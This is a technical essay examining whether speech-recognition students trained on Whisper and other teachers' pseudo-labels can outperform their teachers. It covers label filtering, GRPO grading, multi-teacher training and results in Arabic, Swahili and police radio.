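Minimizing this sum is equivalent to training on a blended target, with 5/9 of the weight on the pseudo-label and 4/9 on the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives "leads" a probability of 0.55 and "Leeds" 0.45, the pseudo-label is "leads", and the blended target for "leads" is 5/9 + 4/9 × 0.55, or 0.8. A student that matches this target on every recording always writes the same word as the teacher.

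The teacher's probabilities can change what the student writes when the student can't tell recordings apart. Suppose (with invented numbers again) that the speaker always says "Leeds". On 60% of the recordings, the teacher gives "leads" a probability of 0.55 and "Leeds" 0.45. On the other 40%, it gives "Leeds" 0.95 and "leads" 0.05. Pseudo-labels alone would teach the student to write "leads". But the teacher's average probability for "leads" is 0.35, which lowers the blended target for "leads" to 0.49, so the student writes "Leeds".

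### Distil-Whisper against its teacher

Gandhi and colleagues used Whisper large-v2, which has 32 encoder layers and 32 decoder layers, as their main teacher model. They copied the whole encoder into the student and froze it, but copied only the first and last decoder layers. The student has 756 million parameters, compared with the teacher's 1.55 billion, and runs 5.8 times faster. Because the encoders are identical, both models convert a recording into the same vectors and can differ only in how they turn those vectors into text.

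The training audio was 21,170 hours from nine public datasets, including audiobooks, phone calls, meetings and parliamentary speeches. Whisper transcribed all of it, taking the most likely token at each step. The recordings came with human transcripts, which Gandhi and colleagues used only for filtering. They discarded any pseudo-label whose WER against the human transcript was above 10%, the threshold they settled on. Training took eight passes through the data and did not use the masking that was so important in self-training.

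On short recordings from sources outside the training data, the student is worse than its teacher.

| Test set | Whisper large-v2 | Student |
|---|---|---|
| CHiME-4 (news) | 11.8% | 14.0% |
| Earnings-22 (financial meetings) | 16.6% | 16.9% |
| FLEURS (read Wikipedia sentences) | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| SPGISpeech (financial meetings) | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| Average | 9.1% | 10.1% |

The claim to beat Whisper is based on four sets of long recordings. The next table splits the errors by type and adds a second pair of models, with the smaller English-only Whisper medium.en as the teacher. The last column shows the number of repeated five-word sequences, a sign of a decoder stuck in a loop.

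| Model | Insertions | Substitutions | Deletions | WER | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 3.3% | 3.9% | 4.5% | 11.7% | 23,792 |
| Its student | 2.1% | 5.3% | 4.2% | 11.6% | 18,503 |
| Whisper medium.en | 3.5% | 4.2% | 4.6% | 12.3% | 23,549 |
| Its student | 2.5% | 5.6% | 4.4% | 12.4% | 18,918 |

Compared with Whisper, the large student has 1.2 points fewer insertions (words nobody said), 0.3 points fewer deletions and 1.4 points more substitutions (wrong words), which leaves it 0.1 points ahead. The medium pair has the same pattern, but the student ends up 0.1 points behind.

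Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the student hallucinates less. That seems plausible, since both insertions and repeats fall, but the insertion rate is a rough measure of hallucination. They also tested a CTC model trained on LibriSpeech. It had only 7,971 repeats, but its insertion rate was 4.8%, higher than that of any of the four models above. Many of its insertions must have been ordinary stray words.

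The bigger problem with this comparison is the decoding method. Both models used a fast method that cuts the recording into overlapping chunks, transcribes them independently and joins the texts where they match. Whisper's original method works through the recording in order and uses several search heuristics to avoid bad output. With that method, the teacher's WER is 10.4%, which is 1.2 points better than the student's. The original method is about ten times slower than chunking, so the student may still be the better choice when speed matters. But the student's 0.1-point lead is weak evidence that a student can exceed its teacher, because the teacher was limited to its weaker decoding method.

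The later Distil-Whisper Large v3.5 leaves it unclear whether a model trained on Whisper's output can outperform Whisper, since on the Open ASR Leaderboard it is more accurate on short clips but less accurate on long recordings.

Gandhi and colleagues have stronger evidence for audio like the training data. They trained student models with different numbers of decoder layers for 10,000 steps each, then scored them on 11 validation sets from the training sources and three from other sources.

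| Decoder layers | In-domain WER | Out-of-domain WER |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (teacher) | 12.8% | 5.3% |
| 16 | 11.3% | 5.4% |
| 8 | 11.6% | 6.0% |
| 4 | 12.0% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 12.6% | 7.4% |

The 16-layer student beats Whisper by 1.5 points in domain and trails it by 0.1 points out of domain. Even the two-layer student is slightly ahead in domain. None of these students trained on the text of a human transcript, so it seems odd at first that they match the human references better than their teacher does.

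### What the filter brings in

The filter explains at least part of this. Gandhi and colleagues trained the two-layer student with several thresholds, again for 10,000 steps.

| Highest WER allowed | Data discarded | In-domain WER | Out-of-domain WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0% | 14.8% | 9.1% |
| 80% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 7.5% |
| 40% | 11.9% | 13.3% | 7.4% |
| 20% | 24.2% | 13.1% | 7.3% |
| 10% | 45.4% | 12.6% | 7.4% |
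| 5% | 60.3% | 12.6% | 7.3% |

Without filtering, the student is two points worse than its teacher on in-domain data. It beats the teacher's 12.8% only at the two strictest thresholds.

Outside the training domains, nearly all of the benefit of filtering comes from removing the worst 6.2% of the data. In these examples, Whisper's text and the human transcript have almost nothing in common, because Whisper hallucinated or the human transcript belongs to other audio. Stricter filtering changes out-of-domain WER by at most 0.2 points, but it keeps lowering in-domain WER.

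One reason may be that a strict filter passes on much of what the human transcripts contain. In an utterance of fewer than ten words, a single error gives a WER above 10%, so the filter keeps a pseudo-label that short only if it matches the human transcript word for word after normalization. Longer ones can contain a few errors. The filter also selects for each dataset's transcription style. If the transcribers of one dataset left out false starts, the pseudo-labels it keeps will mostly be those in which Whisper happened to leave them out too. A student trained on these pseudo-labels can learn that style without seeing a human transcript, and the style would help only on tests from the same dataset. Gandhi and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the way the two columns diverge.

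Distil-Whisper depended on human transcripts as well as machine ones. Humans had transcribed all of its audio, and Gandhi and colleagues used those transcripts to choose the 55% of the data it trained on. They point out that a low filtering threshold keeps mainly easy recordings. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, objects that filtering keeps the teacher's failures out of the student's training data.

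The two-layer student's out-of-domain WER fell from 13.8% with 435 hours of audio to 7.4% with 13,933 hours, but training on the full set didn't lower it further. Having so few decoder layers seems to have limited the student more than the amount of audio did, since the 16-layer student reached 5.4%.

### Arabic and Swahili

Other groups have used the recipe for other languages. Kotoba-Whisper, for example, is a Japanese student of Whisper large-v3. The largest improvements over Whisper are in Arabic, where the teacher is much weaker than in English.

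Waheed, Kadaoui and Abdul-Mageed (2024), in *To Distill or Not to Distill?*, distilled large-v2 into Arabic-only students. They used the same loss weights as Gandhi and colleagues but kept more decoder layers and set the filter at a lenient 80%. That still removed about 28% of the labels, compared with 6.2% in English. They tested the students on five public sets and a new 13-hour set drawn from television series in five dialects, which native speakers transcribed for the study.

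The best student has 16 decoder layers and all 32 encoder layers, and was trained on a sample of about 500 hours. Its average WER over the ten sets is 45.0%, against 55.1% for its teacher. It also beats Whisper large-v3 (49.5%) and Meta's SeamlessM4T-large-v2 (47.0%), a multilingual model about twice the student's size.

More than half of the ten-point gain comes from two of the ten sets. WER falls from 106.4% to 74.6% on Algerian speech and from 99.2% to 76.6% on Moroccan. The other sets vary a good deal:

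| Test set | Whisper large-v2 | Best student |
|---|---|---|
| FLEURS (standard Arabic) | 11.4% | 11.1% |
| Common Voice (mostly standard) | 19.6% | 17.1% |
| MGB-2 (broadcasts, mostly standard) | 26.5% | 19.7% |
| MGB-3 (Egyptian) | 53.0% | 40.7% |
| Jordanian | 42.3% | 41.6% |
| Palestinian | 51.1% | 51.4% |
| Emirati | 63.8% | 53.5% |
| Yemeni | 77.3% | 63.5% |

Where Whisper works reasonably well, the student often nearly ties with it. The exceptions are the two MGB sets and, to a lesser extent, Common Voice, and the student trained on other recordings from all three collections. On sources it did not train on, the student wins by a large margin only on dialects that Whisper transcribes badly. Whisper's WER on Algerian speech is above 100%, which suggests that a good part of its output there was loops or invented text. On the same recordings, the student's character error rate is 33.3%,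 compared with 71.7% for Whisper. The student often misspells words, but its output resembles what the speaker said.

A student can avoid this kind of failure without recognizing dialect words any better. If the filter removes the looping and invented labels, the student may still learn to follow the audio on recordings like the discarded ones, an effect Lang and colleagues call coverage expansion. Waheed and colleagues tested large-v2 with default settings, so more careful decoding might also have removed some of the loops.

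Human transcripts decided which labels to keep here too. In a follow-up, Waheed, Kadaoui and colleagues (2024), in *uDistil-Whisper*, tried to do without them. They scored pseudo-labels in several other ways and discarded the worst 27% or so:

- A second recognizer, SeamlessM4T-large-v2, transcribed the same audio, and a large difference between the two transcripts counted against the label.
- SONAR, a model that maps speech and text to vectors in a shared space, measured how close the label was to the audio.
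- Whisper's own probabilities for the words it wrote gave a confidence score.

They also tried a language model's score for the text, and a comparison between the recording and speech synthesized from the label. The table shows results for a student with 16 decoder layers and a training set of about 100 hours before filtering. SADA is a set of Saudi recordings outside the training data. The averages in the confidence row come from the study's scores for individual test sets.

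| Model | Five public sets | SADA | Five new dialects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 (teacher) | 41.9% | 69.8% | 68.2% |
| Student, no filter | 40.1% | 70.7% | 65.8% |
| Student, filtered by Whisper's confidence | 37.5% | 66.2% | 65.0% |
| Student, filtered by second recognizer | 36.3% | 64.6% | 62.6% |
| Student, filtered by SONAR | 35.5% | 58.7% | 60.6% |
| Student, filtered by human transcripts | 35.3% | 66.9% | 61.1% |

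Filtering with SONAR works about as well as filtering with human transcripts, and better on SADA. Filtering without human transcripts still relies on models other than the teacher. SeamlessM4T-large-v2, used as a judge, is more accurate than the teacher in Arabic and so brings in knowledge that the teacher lacks, and SONAR is also trained separately.

The confidence row is stronger evidence, because that filter uses only the teacher. The student still beats the teacher on all three groups of tests, by 3 to 4 points. It does worse on the two public sets where Whisper is strongest, with a WER of 14.5% against Whisper's 11.4% on FLEURS and 20.3% against 19.6% on Common Voice. As in the first study, the student's gains come from speech that the teacher transcribes badly.

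Whether a student outperforms Whisper also depends on the student's size. The follow-up's figures only partly support the claim in Waheed and colleagues' first paper that students trained without any filtering still outperform Whisper. The unfiltered student does better than Whisper on two groups of tests and worse on the third. A smaller one, with half of the encoder layers removed as well, does worse on all three, at 43.1%, 78.4% and 71.2%.

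The follow-up repeated the experiment in Swahili, with the second recognizer as the filter.

| Test set | Whisper large-v2 | Student |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBible | 101.3% | 58.9% |
| Common Voice | 117.1% | 70.4% |
| ALFFA | 217.1% | 73.8% |
| DVoice (new source) | 214.6% | 114.9% |
| AMMI-LigAikuma (new source) | 46.7% | 52.2% |
| FLEURS (new source) | 54.6% | 51.8% |

The student's very large gains are all on test sets where Whisper's word error rate (WER) is above 100%. On Swahili, the student lowers WER from 217% to 74%, which is useful to Swahili speakers, but an empty transcript would score 100%. On the two sets where Whisper's output is usable, the student does better than Whisper on one and worse on the other.

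### Whisper large-v3 as a student

The students described so far are smaller than their teachers, but Whisper large-v3 is the same size as its teacher, large-v2, and trained on far more audio. According to OpenAI's *Whisper* model card, the training data for large-v3 consisted of 1 million hours with weak transcripts and 4 million hours (80% of the total) that large-v2 had transcribed. OpenAI reports that large-v3 makes 10% to 20% fewer errors than large-v2 across a wide range of languages.

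Other people's tests also mostly show an improvement. Zolkepli found that WER fell from 4.5% to 3.5% on LibriSpeech's clean recordings, from 41.6% to 34.5% on speech mixed with noise, and from 35.4% to 31.8% on Malaysian speech. In Waheed and colleagues' Arabic tests, the average fell from 55.1% to 49.5%, but almost all of the gain came from the five public sets, where WER fell from 41.9% to 31.4%. On the five new dialect sets it fell only from 68.2% to 67.7%, while an Arabic student model trained on about 500 hours of large-v2's labels reached 56.9%. Perhaps the 5 million hours contained a lot of audio like the public sets and little everyday dialect.

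So a model that learned mostly from large-v2's transcripts is clearly more accurate than large-v2 on new recordings. The architecture is almost unchanged (the input has 128 frequency bands instead of 80, and there is a new token for Cantonese), so a bigger network can't be the reason. But the weak transcripts also grew, from 680,000 hours to 1 million, and they may have corrected errors that large-v2's transcripts repeated. The model card has no error rate for the 4 million hours of large-v2 transcripts, no mention of a filter, and no result for a model trained on the 1 million hours alone. Without that last result, we can't tell whether large-v2's transcripts or the extra weak transcripts raised accuracy.

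OpenAI later cut large-v3's decoder from 32 layers to four and fine-tuned the result. *Whisper large-v3-turbo* describes the loss of quality as minor. Zolkepli's measurements support this, at least for accuracy on speech. The shortened model matches large-v3 on LibriSpeech and on Malaysian speech, and is 1.6 points worse on speech in noise.

### Granary, Canary and Parakeet

NVIDIA has made the most extensive use of Whisper's transcripts to build new recognizers. The *Granary* corpus began as 1.06 million hours of YouTube videos, parliamentary recordings and audiobooks. Its developers used Whisper large-v3's transcripts even for YouTube videos that already had captions, because they found the transcripts helped them segment the audio better.

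Their filter needs no human transcripts. It checks Whisper's output for problems such as repeated phrases, absurdly long words, sentences from a list of common hallucinations, too many or too few characters for the length of the audio, or the wrong language. Filtering left 643,000 hours. A large language model then corrected punctuation and capitalization. If its version differed from Whisper's by more than 5% of characters, the developers kept Whisper's.

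The Granary paper compares its dataset with MOSEL, an earlier release of Whisper transcripts for the same European Parliament recordings. The same 120-million-parameter recognizer was trained on either 23,500 hours from MOSEL or 14,000 hours from Granary. Average WER on the Open ASR Leaderboard's English sets was 12.68% with MOSEL and 12.57% with Granary. The gap was wider on FLEURS, at 15.77% and 13.93%, while Granary did slightly worse on Common Voice. In Croatian, 2,100 hours from Granary did a little better than 2,700 from MOSEL. Cleaner segmentation and filtering can evidently make up for discarding a lot of audio. Because both sets of labels come from Whisper, the experiment doesn't show whether a model trained on them can exceed Whisper.

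*Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues, 2025) reports that Canary-1B-v2, which was built on Granary, outperforms Whisper large-v3 in English and runs ten times faster. Zolkepli quotes an average word error rate across Canary's 25 languages of 8.1% for Canary and 9.9% for Whisper.

Sekoyan and colleagues trained Canary on Granary plus 227,000 hours of speech with human labels. The human-labeled speech made up about 13% of the training set, which totals 1.7 million hours when translation examples are counted. The team also added 36,000 hours of audio without speech, paired with empty transcripts, partly to counteract hallucinations that the model might inherit from Whisper.

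The last stage of training seems to have been what put Canary ahead of Whisper large-v3 in English. After pre-training on the full mixture, Canary's average WER on the leaderboard's English sets was 8.36%, worse than the 7.44% listed for Whisper. Sekoyan and colleagues then fine-tuned it for 10,000 steps on a higher-quality selection, which included the human-labelled data and the YouTube part of Granary. This lowered the English average to 7.15% and the average over FLEURS's 25 languages from 11.03% to 8.40%, but WER on CoVoST2, a set with more spontaneous speech, rose from 8.31% to 8.85%.

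The human labels may not account for all of this gain, because the fine-tuning also changed the balance between languages and tasks. The English figure had been 7.54% before transcription data for the other languages and translation out of English were added to the mixture, so some of the later gain may have only undone the damage from adding them.

Another problem with the multilingual comparison is that Sekoyan and colleagues test on FLEURS and Multilingual LibriSpeech, and Canary's human-labelled training data includes recordings from both. The tests are therefore in domain for Canary but, by design, not for Whisper. As we saw with Distil-Whisper, a student can lead its teacher by 1.5 points in domain and have no lead elsewhere.

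Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3 is the smaller of the two models, with 600 million parameters. It trained first on the transcription part of the same mixture, around 660,000 hours, and then for 5,000 steps on 7,500 hours from the human-labelled collection. It is a transducer, whereas Whisper and Canary are encoder-decoder models.

Because so much changed at once, a lead over Whisper doesn't show what happened to Whisper's errors. Canary may have corrected some of them by pooling similar recordings, the human labels may have corrected them, or the encoder may simply be better suited to speech. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train a model with the same recipe but without the human-labelled hours, then compare it with large-v3 on recordings from sources that neither model trained on. A second run with gold transcripts in place of Whisper's would show how much the pseudo-labels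 still reduce accuracy. NVIDIA has enough human-labelled audio to try this on a smaller scale by having Whisper relabel part of it.

Canary's lead also applies only to the 25 languages it covers, while Whisper covers 99. Zolkepli gives this as the main reason Whisper is still the default choice in 2026. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, counts about 4.6 million downloads of Whisper large-v3 a month, compared with 568,000 for Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3 and 55,000 for Canary-1B-v2. NVIDIA has since extended its coverage to 40 languages with Nemotron-3.5-ASR-Streaming, a recognizer for live speech that its *Featured Models* lists alongside Parakeet and Canary.

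## Experiments that vary the quality of the teacher

A cleaner experiment than comparing Canary with Whisper is to change only the source of the labels, keeping the student and the audio the same. Kumar and colleagues did this in their bank-call study, with seven teachers and two training methods. With ordinary fine-tuning, the student always had a higher error rate than its labels. The other method uses the pseudo-label only to grade the student's own attempts, and with six of the seven teachers, the student had a lower error rate than its labels.

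### One student and seven teachers

The student joins a speech encoder to a language model with a billion parameters. Training adjusts only a small network between them and some extra weights added to the language model. The student first trained on audiobooks, then on the 54 hours of calls, with labels from four Whisper models or from three newer models that accept audio. In the table, "GRPO" is the grading method explained in the next subsection.

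| Teacher | WER of labels | Fine-tuned student | GRPO student | Labels minus GRPO student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Tiny | 26.42% | 32.11% | 14.06% | 12.36 |
| Whisper Small | 17.23% | 20.23% | 12.71% | 4.52 |
| Whisper Medium | 16.61% | 18.11% | 12.58% | 4.03 |
| Whisper Large-V3 | 14.61% | 17.21% | 12.17% | 2.44 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 12.46% | 14.34% | 11.81% | 0.65 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 12.44% | 14.96% | 11.83% | 0.61 |
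| Qwen3 ASR | 11.05% | 13.83% | 11.35% | −0.30 |
| Gold transcripts | | 10.27% | 10.78% | |

When the teacher changes from Large-V3 to Tiny, the labels get worse by 11.8 points, the fine-tuned student by 14.9, and the GRPO student by only 1.9.

GRPO with Tiny's labels beats fine-tuning on Large-V3's, and Kumar and colleagues stress that the training method therefore matters more here than the teacher. This is true among the Whisper models, but fine-tuning on Qwen3's labels gives 13.83%, slightly better than GRPO with Tiny's labels, so a good enough teacher can make up for fine-tuning being the cruder method.

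The GRPO student's lead over its labels shrinks as the teachers improve, and disappears with Qwen3. Even gold transcripts bring this student only to 10.78% with GRPO, so it seems unable to get much below 11% or to improve on labels that are already about that accurate.

For the performance gap recovered (PGR), I take the gold-trained student from the same training method. With GRPO, Tiny's labels give

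$$\frac{26.42 - 14.06}{26.42 - 10.78} \approx 0.79$$

and Large-V3's give (14.61 − 12.17) / (14.61 − 10.78), or about 0.64. With fine-tuning, the values are −0.35 and −0.60.

None of these is a proper PGR, because the labels were scored on the training calls rather than the test calls. If the test calls are easier and each Whisper model's WER on them is two points lower, the PGR for Tiny, the weakest teacher, barely moves, to 0.76, but the PGR for Large-V3, the strongest Whisper teacher, drops to 0.24. The Tiny result is therefore fairly robust, unlike the Large-V3 result. For Qwen3 the formula gives −1.1, but the two error rates in its denominator are only 0.27 points apart, so the value is meaningless.

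Kumar and colleagues found the same ordering of methods on two smaller sets of calls. With Large-V3's labels, the error rates on healthcare calls were 18.72% for fine-tuning and 14.64% for GRPO. On insurance calls, the error rates were 19.59% and 15.70%. The paper doesn't report error rates for the labels in these two domains, so we don't know whether either student was more accurate than its labels.

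### Grading the student's own attempts

GRPO stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement-learning method that came out of work on reasoning in language models. For each recording, the student produces four transcripts by drawing tokens at random according to its own probabilities. Each transcript $y^{(i)}$ gets a reward for matching the pseudo-label $\tilde y$:

$$r_i = 1 - \text{WER}(y^{(i)}, \tilde y)$$

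The program then compares each reward with the others in the group,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the four rewards and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The result, $A_i$, is called the advantage. Training makes transcripts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A penalty also discourages the student from moving far from the model it started as.

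Suppose a customer says "I want to move fifty pounds to my savings account", and the teacher transcribes "fifty" as "fifteen". The student's four attempts all begin with "I want to move" and continue as follows.

| Attempt | Errors against the speech | Errors against the label | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fifty pounds to my savings account | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | +1.41 |
| fifty pounds to my saving account | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 |
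| fifty pounds to my savings count | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| fifty pounds to my saving count | 2 | 3 | 0.7 | −1.41 |

All four attempts lose 0.1 for "fifty", so the mean falls by 0.1 and the loss cancels when the program subtracts the mean. With a correct label, the rewards would be 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and the advantages would be the same. The student learns to prefer "savings account" and learns nothing about the amount. Fine-tuning on the same label would push the student towards "fifteen".

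The cancellation fails if one of the attempts contains the wrong word. If the third attempt is instead "fifteen pounds to my savings account", which matches the label, the rewards become 0.9, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.7. The attempt with "fifteen" then has the largest advantage, +1.34, and the fully correct one has only +0.45.

So the outcome depends on how often the untrained student makes the same mistake as the teacher. Kumar and colleagues found each wrong label word in 10% to 30% of the student's attempts before GRPO training. If the four attempts in a group were independent and every wrong word equally likely, at least one attempt would contain a given wrong word 34% to 76% of the time. The real share is probably lower, because plausible mistakes tend to appear in several of the four attempts and implausible ones in none. Complete cancellation still can't be the full explanation, because an error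 that does appear in the group becomes somewhat more likely. Kumar and colleagues therefore call the mechanism "self-limiting rather than self-correcting".

This protection differs from the one in the frequency argument, under which a student learns any systematic error that outnumbers the right answer. If a teacher wrote "leads" for "Leeds" on every recording, GRPO would still leave the student's "Leeds" unchanged as long as none of the student's attempts contained "leads". If one attempt in ten did, rewarding those attempts over thousands of recordings might slowly make the error more common.

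The student can be inaccurate at the start. This one did badly on bank calls before it trained on them, though most of its mistakes were different from Whisper's. But a student must be able to produce the right words, and Kumar and colleagues' English-trained student could not do so in Hindi, Hebrew, Vietnamese or Serbian. It wrote English-like approximations in Latin letters, so every attempt had a WER above 100% against the label. GRPO then favoured whichever attempt looked most like the target language, regardless of what the speaker had said.

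After a first stage of fine-tuning taught the student the script, GRPO lowered the character error rate in all four languages, for example from 58.78% to 49.92% in Vietnamese. These students did better than students that went through both stages with gold transcripts, by 5 points in Hindi and slightly in the other languages. But they weren't more accurate than their labels. Whisper's Vietnamese labels had a *word* error rate of 6.08%, while the student got about half of the characters wrong. Each language had less than six hours of training audio.

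### Which errors the students copy

Kumar and colleagues also counted how many of the wrong words in the labels reappear in the trained student's output. After fine-tuning, the student copies nearly all of them, however many errors the label contains. After GRPO, it copies 68% of them when the label has one error, and the share falls steadily to 27% when the label has eleven or more. The paper's abstract gives only the 27% figure, the most favourable case.

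Their explanation for the fall is that, to reproduce a badly corrupted label, a student would have to miss the correct word many times in one attempt. This explains why the student rarely copies *all* the errors in such a label, but not why it copies a smaller *share* of them. If each error had the same independent chance of being copied, the share would be the same in every group. A simpler possibility is that badly corrupted labels contain different kinds of errors. A single wrong word often sounds like the right one, and the student may well confuse the same pair. A label with eleven wrong words may contain a loop or an invented sentence that the student would never produce by itself.

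The types of error fit this. With Tiny's labels, GRPO's WER is 18 points lower than fine-tuning's, and 13 of those points come from fewer insertions. Some of that reduction is unrelated to bad labels, because GRPO also produces fewer insertions than fine-tuning with gold transcripts (1.79 points against 2.99), along with more deletions (3.50 against 2.13). Grading by WER seems to make this student output fewer words in general.

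The copying could come from going over a small set too many times. Both methods made five passes through the 54 hours, and the published settings don't include input masking, which helped the self-trained models a lot. Near-total copying looks like memorization, because a student that had only learned Whisper's habits would reproduce the common mistakes and miss the odd ones.

But memorizing the labels for old calls would not by itself cause errors on new ones, and the student trained on Tiny's labels inserts 15.17 words per hundred on the test calls. It must also have learned something general from those labels. The fine-tuned student had a WER of 10.27% after the same five passes over gold transcripts, so repetition alone does not ruin the student, though repetition combined with wrong labels may. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier research in which networks learn regular patterns before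 they memorize noise. If that happened here, a student stopped after one pass might have done much better. Moniri and Hassani note that in their two-layer model, too much training on the teacher's labels can make the student forget the hard part of the task that it knew from pre-training.

The bank-call study has no run with fewer passes or more audio. It also doesn't separate the effect of GRPO's grading from that of its other training settings. GRPO used a learning rate (the size of each training step) one fifth as large as fine-tuning's, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. I'd want to see fine-tuning with the same learning rate and penalty before attributing the whole improvement to the grading.

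Another experiment shows that the copying is hard to undo. When GRPO followed fine-tuning on Tiny's labels, WER fell only to 22.77%, compared with 14.06% for GRPO alone. After fine-tuning, the wrong label words appeared in more than 95% of the student's attempts. The attempts were so alike that the standard deviation of their rewards dropped from 0.06–0.09 to about 0.01, which left GRPO little difference in reward to learn from. The same sequence with gold transcripts gave the lowest WER of all, 9.49%.

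### Letting the student stay unsure

In an earlier Google study, changing the loss also helped, without any sampling. *Robust Knowledge Distillation from RNN-T Models with Noisy Training Labels*, by Zeineldeen, Audhkhasi and colleagues, compared five transducer teachers of different quality. The student trained from scratch, with gold transcripts for 10% of each batch. The researchers tested it on AMI, a collection of meetings recorded with close and distant microphones.

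Ordinary pseudo-labels from the weakest teacher made the student worse on close-microphone speech. Its WER was 28.2%, compared with 24.5% for the same design trained only on 250 hours of gold transcripts. On distant microphones, where the gold-only student did much worse, the same labels reduced WER slightly, from 48.6% to 45.9%.

Their alternative asks the student to match how probable the teacher found its own transcript:

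$$L = \left|\log P_\text{teacher}(\tilde y \mid x) - \log P_\text{student}(\tilde y \mid x)\right|$$

If the teacher gave its transcript a probability of 0.2, the loss is zero once the student also gives it 0.2, whereas ordinary training would keep pushing the student's probability towards 1. When the teacher has low confidence in a bad transcript, the student therefore learns that low confidence along with the words. The student beat three of the five teachers on the meetings with this loss, but only the weakest with a loss that matches probabilities token by token.

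The study also has results from Google's voice search, where the student starts as a copy of the teacher.

| Language | Teacher | Student, ordinary pseudo-labels | Student, matched probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 16.4% | 15.4% | 15.0% |
| Malayalam | 33.4% | 37.5% | 33.9% |

In Bengali, the student beats its teacher even with ordinary pseudo-labels. In Malayalam, it gets clearly worse with them, and the new loss prevents most of the decline but doesn't make the student better than its teacher. The Malayalam teacher makes twice as many errors as the Bengali one, which could explain the difference, but Malayalam also had less unlabelled audio (42,500 hours against 75,000). When Zeineldeen and colleagues used a better teacher that could look ahead in the recording, the student, which couldn't look ahead, did worse than the teacher in both languages.

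Khorram and colleagues at Google later studied this question in a 2025 paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Speech Recognition*, using the name Burns and colleagues gave it for text.

### Several teachers with different mistakes

The Bengali result suggests that fine-tuning does not always fail as it did on bank calls, and an experiment with audiobooks provides another example. Agrawal, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning When to Trust Which Teacher for Weakly Supervised ASR*, split LibriSpeech's speakers into three random groups and trained one teacher on each. The teachers then transcribed 10,000 hours of other audiobooks to train a student of the same size and design. Each pair below gives the WER on LibriSpeech's clean test set, then on its harder one.

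| System | WER |
|---|---|
| Best single teacher | 10.82/25.27 |
| The three teachers' transcripts combined by vote | 9.32/22.84 |
| Student of the best teacher | 10.03/23.69 |
| Student of all three, equal weights | 7.79/19.93 |
| Student of all three, learned weights | 7.47/19.37 |

With ordinary training on one teacher's labels, the student beats that teacher by 0.8 and 1.6 points. This student was trained on almost 200 times as much audio as the bank-call student, and it was also trained with masking.

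A student trained by three teachers does much better than one trained by a single teacher. With equal weights, the student trains on all three transcripts of each recording, so two teachers can outvote the third one's habitual mistakes. The student even beats the teachers' combined vote by 1.5 and 2.9 points. Part of the gain from using three teachers comes from their training data, since together they had learned from all 960 hours of gold transcripts and each one alone from only about a third.

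The learned weights come from a separate network that takes in the recording and the three transcripts and estimates which is best. On the test and development recordings, it picked the best teacher 49% to 61% of the time. It improves on equal weighting by only 0.3 and 0.6 points, and training it took 100 hours of gold transcripts, so it doesn't suit developers who have none. In a second run on LibriSpeech's own audio, the learned weights gave 7.53/18.93, close to the ceiling of 7.41/18.24 from choosing the truly best transcript for every recording.

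### Police radio

Police radio, with its static, short bursts of speech and number codes, is worse audio than any of these teachers had to label. In *Pretrained ASR Pseudo-labeling for Noisy Police Audio*, Chaparala, Huang and colleagues (2026) used about 24 hours of training audio each from Baltimore and Chicago, and two recognizers, Whisper large-v3 and Qwen3-ASR. They tested the models on the same recordings before and after training, which avoids the mismatch in the bank-call figures.

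In most of the runs, a model trained on its own transcripts, and the researchers compared several ways of choosing which ones to keep. One method drops transcripts that the model gave low probability. Another describes the setting to Llama 3, a language model, and asks whether the transcript is plausible police radio. For comparison, the researchers also tried keeping only transcripts with a WER of at most 20% against human transcripts, which is possible only when human transcripts already exist.

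| Training labels | Baltimore, Qwen3 | Baltimore, Whisper | Chicago, Qwen3 | Chicago, Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.11% | 36.90% | 34.39% | 43.51% |
| Own, only obvious loops removed | 35.97% | 38.56% | 31.53% | 39.86% |
| Own, filtered by confidence | 35.62% | 37.57% | 31.46% | 39.35% |
| Own, filtered by Llama | 34.96% | 36.85% | 30.51% | 39.05% |
| Other model's, filtered by Llama | 33.65% | 35.46% | 32.60% | 35.37% |
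| Own, filtered by human transcripts | 32.76% | 35.17% | 26.99% | 35.67% |

Even labels with a word error rate (WER) of around 40% can improve the model that produced them, though the gains on the Baltimore audio are small and Whisper gets worse unless the labels are filtered well. Confidence is a poor filter here because the models' confidence scores are nearly as high for bad transcripts as for good ones. Filtering by confidence removed less than two hours of audio in every case, while filtering with Llama removed six to eight hours and gave better results each time.

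The last row shows how much choosing better labels could still help. That filter keeps only 5.6 to 9.2 hours but gives the lowest WER in three of the four columns. As in Distil-Whisper, though, it indirectly brings human transcripts into the training.

The row in which the models teach each other is more relevant to whether a model can exceed its teacher. In Baltimore, the two models start out about equally good. Each improves more when trained on the other's labels than on its own, and ends up better than both original models. In Chicago, Qwen3's error rate falls from 34.39% to 32.60% after training on labels from a model with an error rate of 43.51% on the same test, although its own labels would have lowered it further.

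Goel and colleagues ask how a student text model that is right 60% of the time can reach 75% by learning from a teacher text model that is right 70% of the time. They answer that the two models know different things. This explanation seems to fit the Baltimore result, but it remains a guess because Chaparala and colleagues didn't measure how much the two recognizers' errors overlap.

Qwen3 also relabeled the audio and trained again, for three rounds in all. WER fell from 35.17% after the first round to 34.73% after the third in Baltimore, and from 30.42% to 30.13% in Chicago. Llama accepted more transcripts each round, but the WER of the accepted ones also rose, from 33.40% to 36.60% in Baltimore. Some of this rise may come from harder recordings that now passed the filter. It could also mean that Qwen3 was learning to write text that looks like police radio, which is all Llama could check,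 since it never received the audio.

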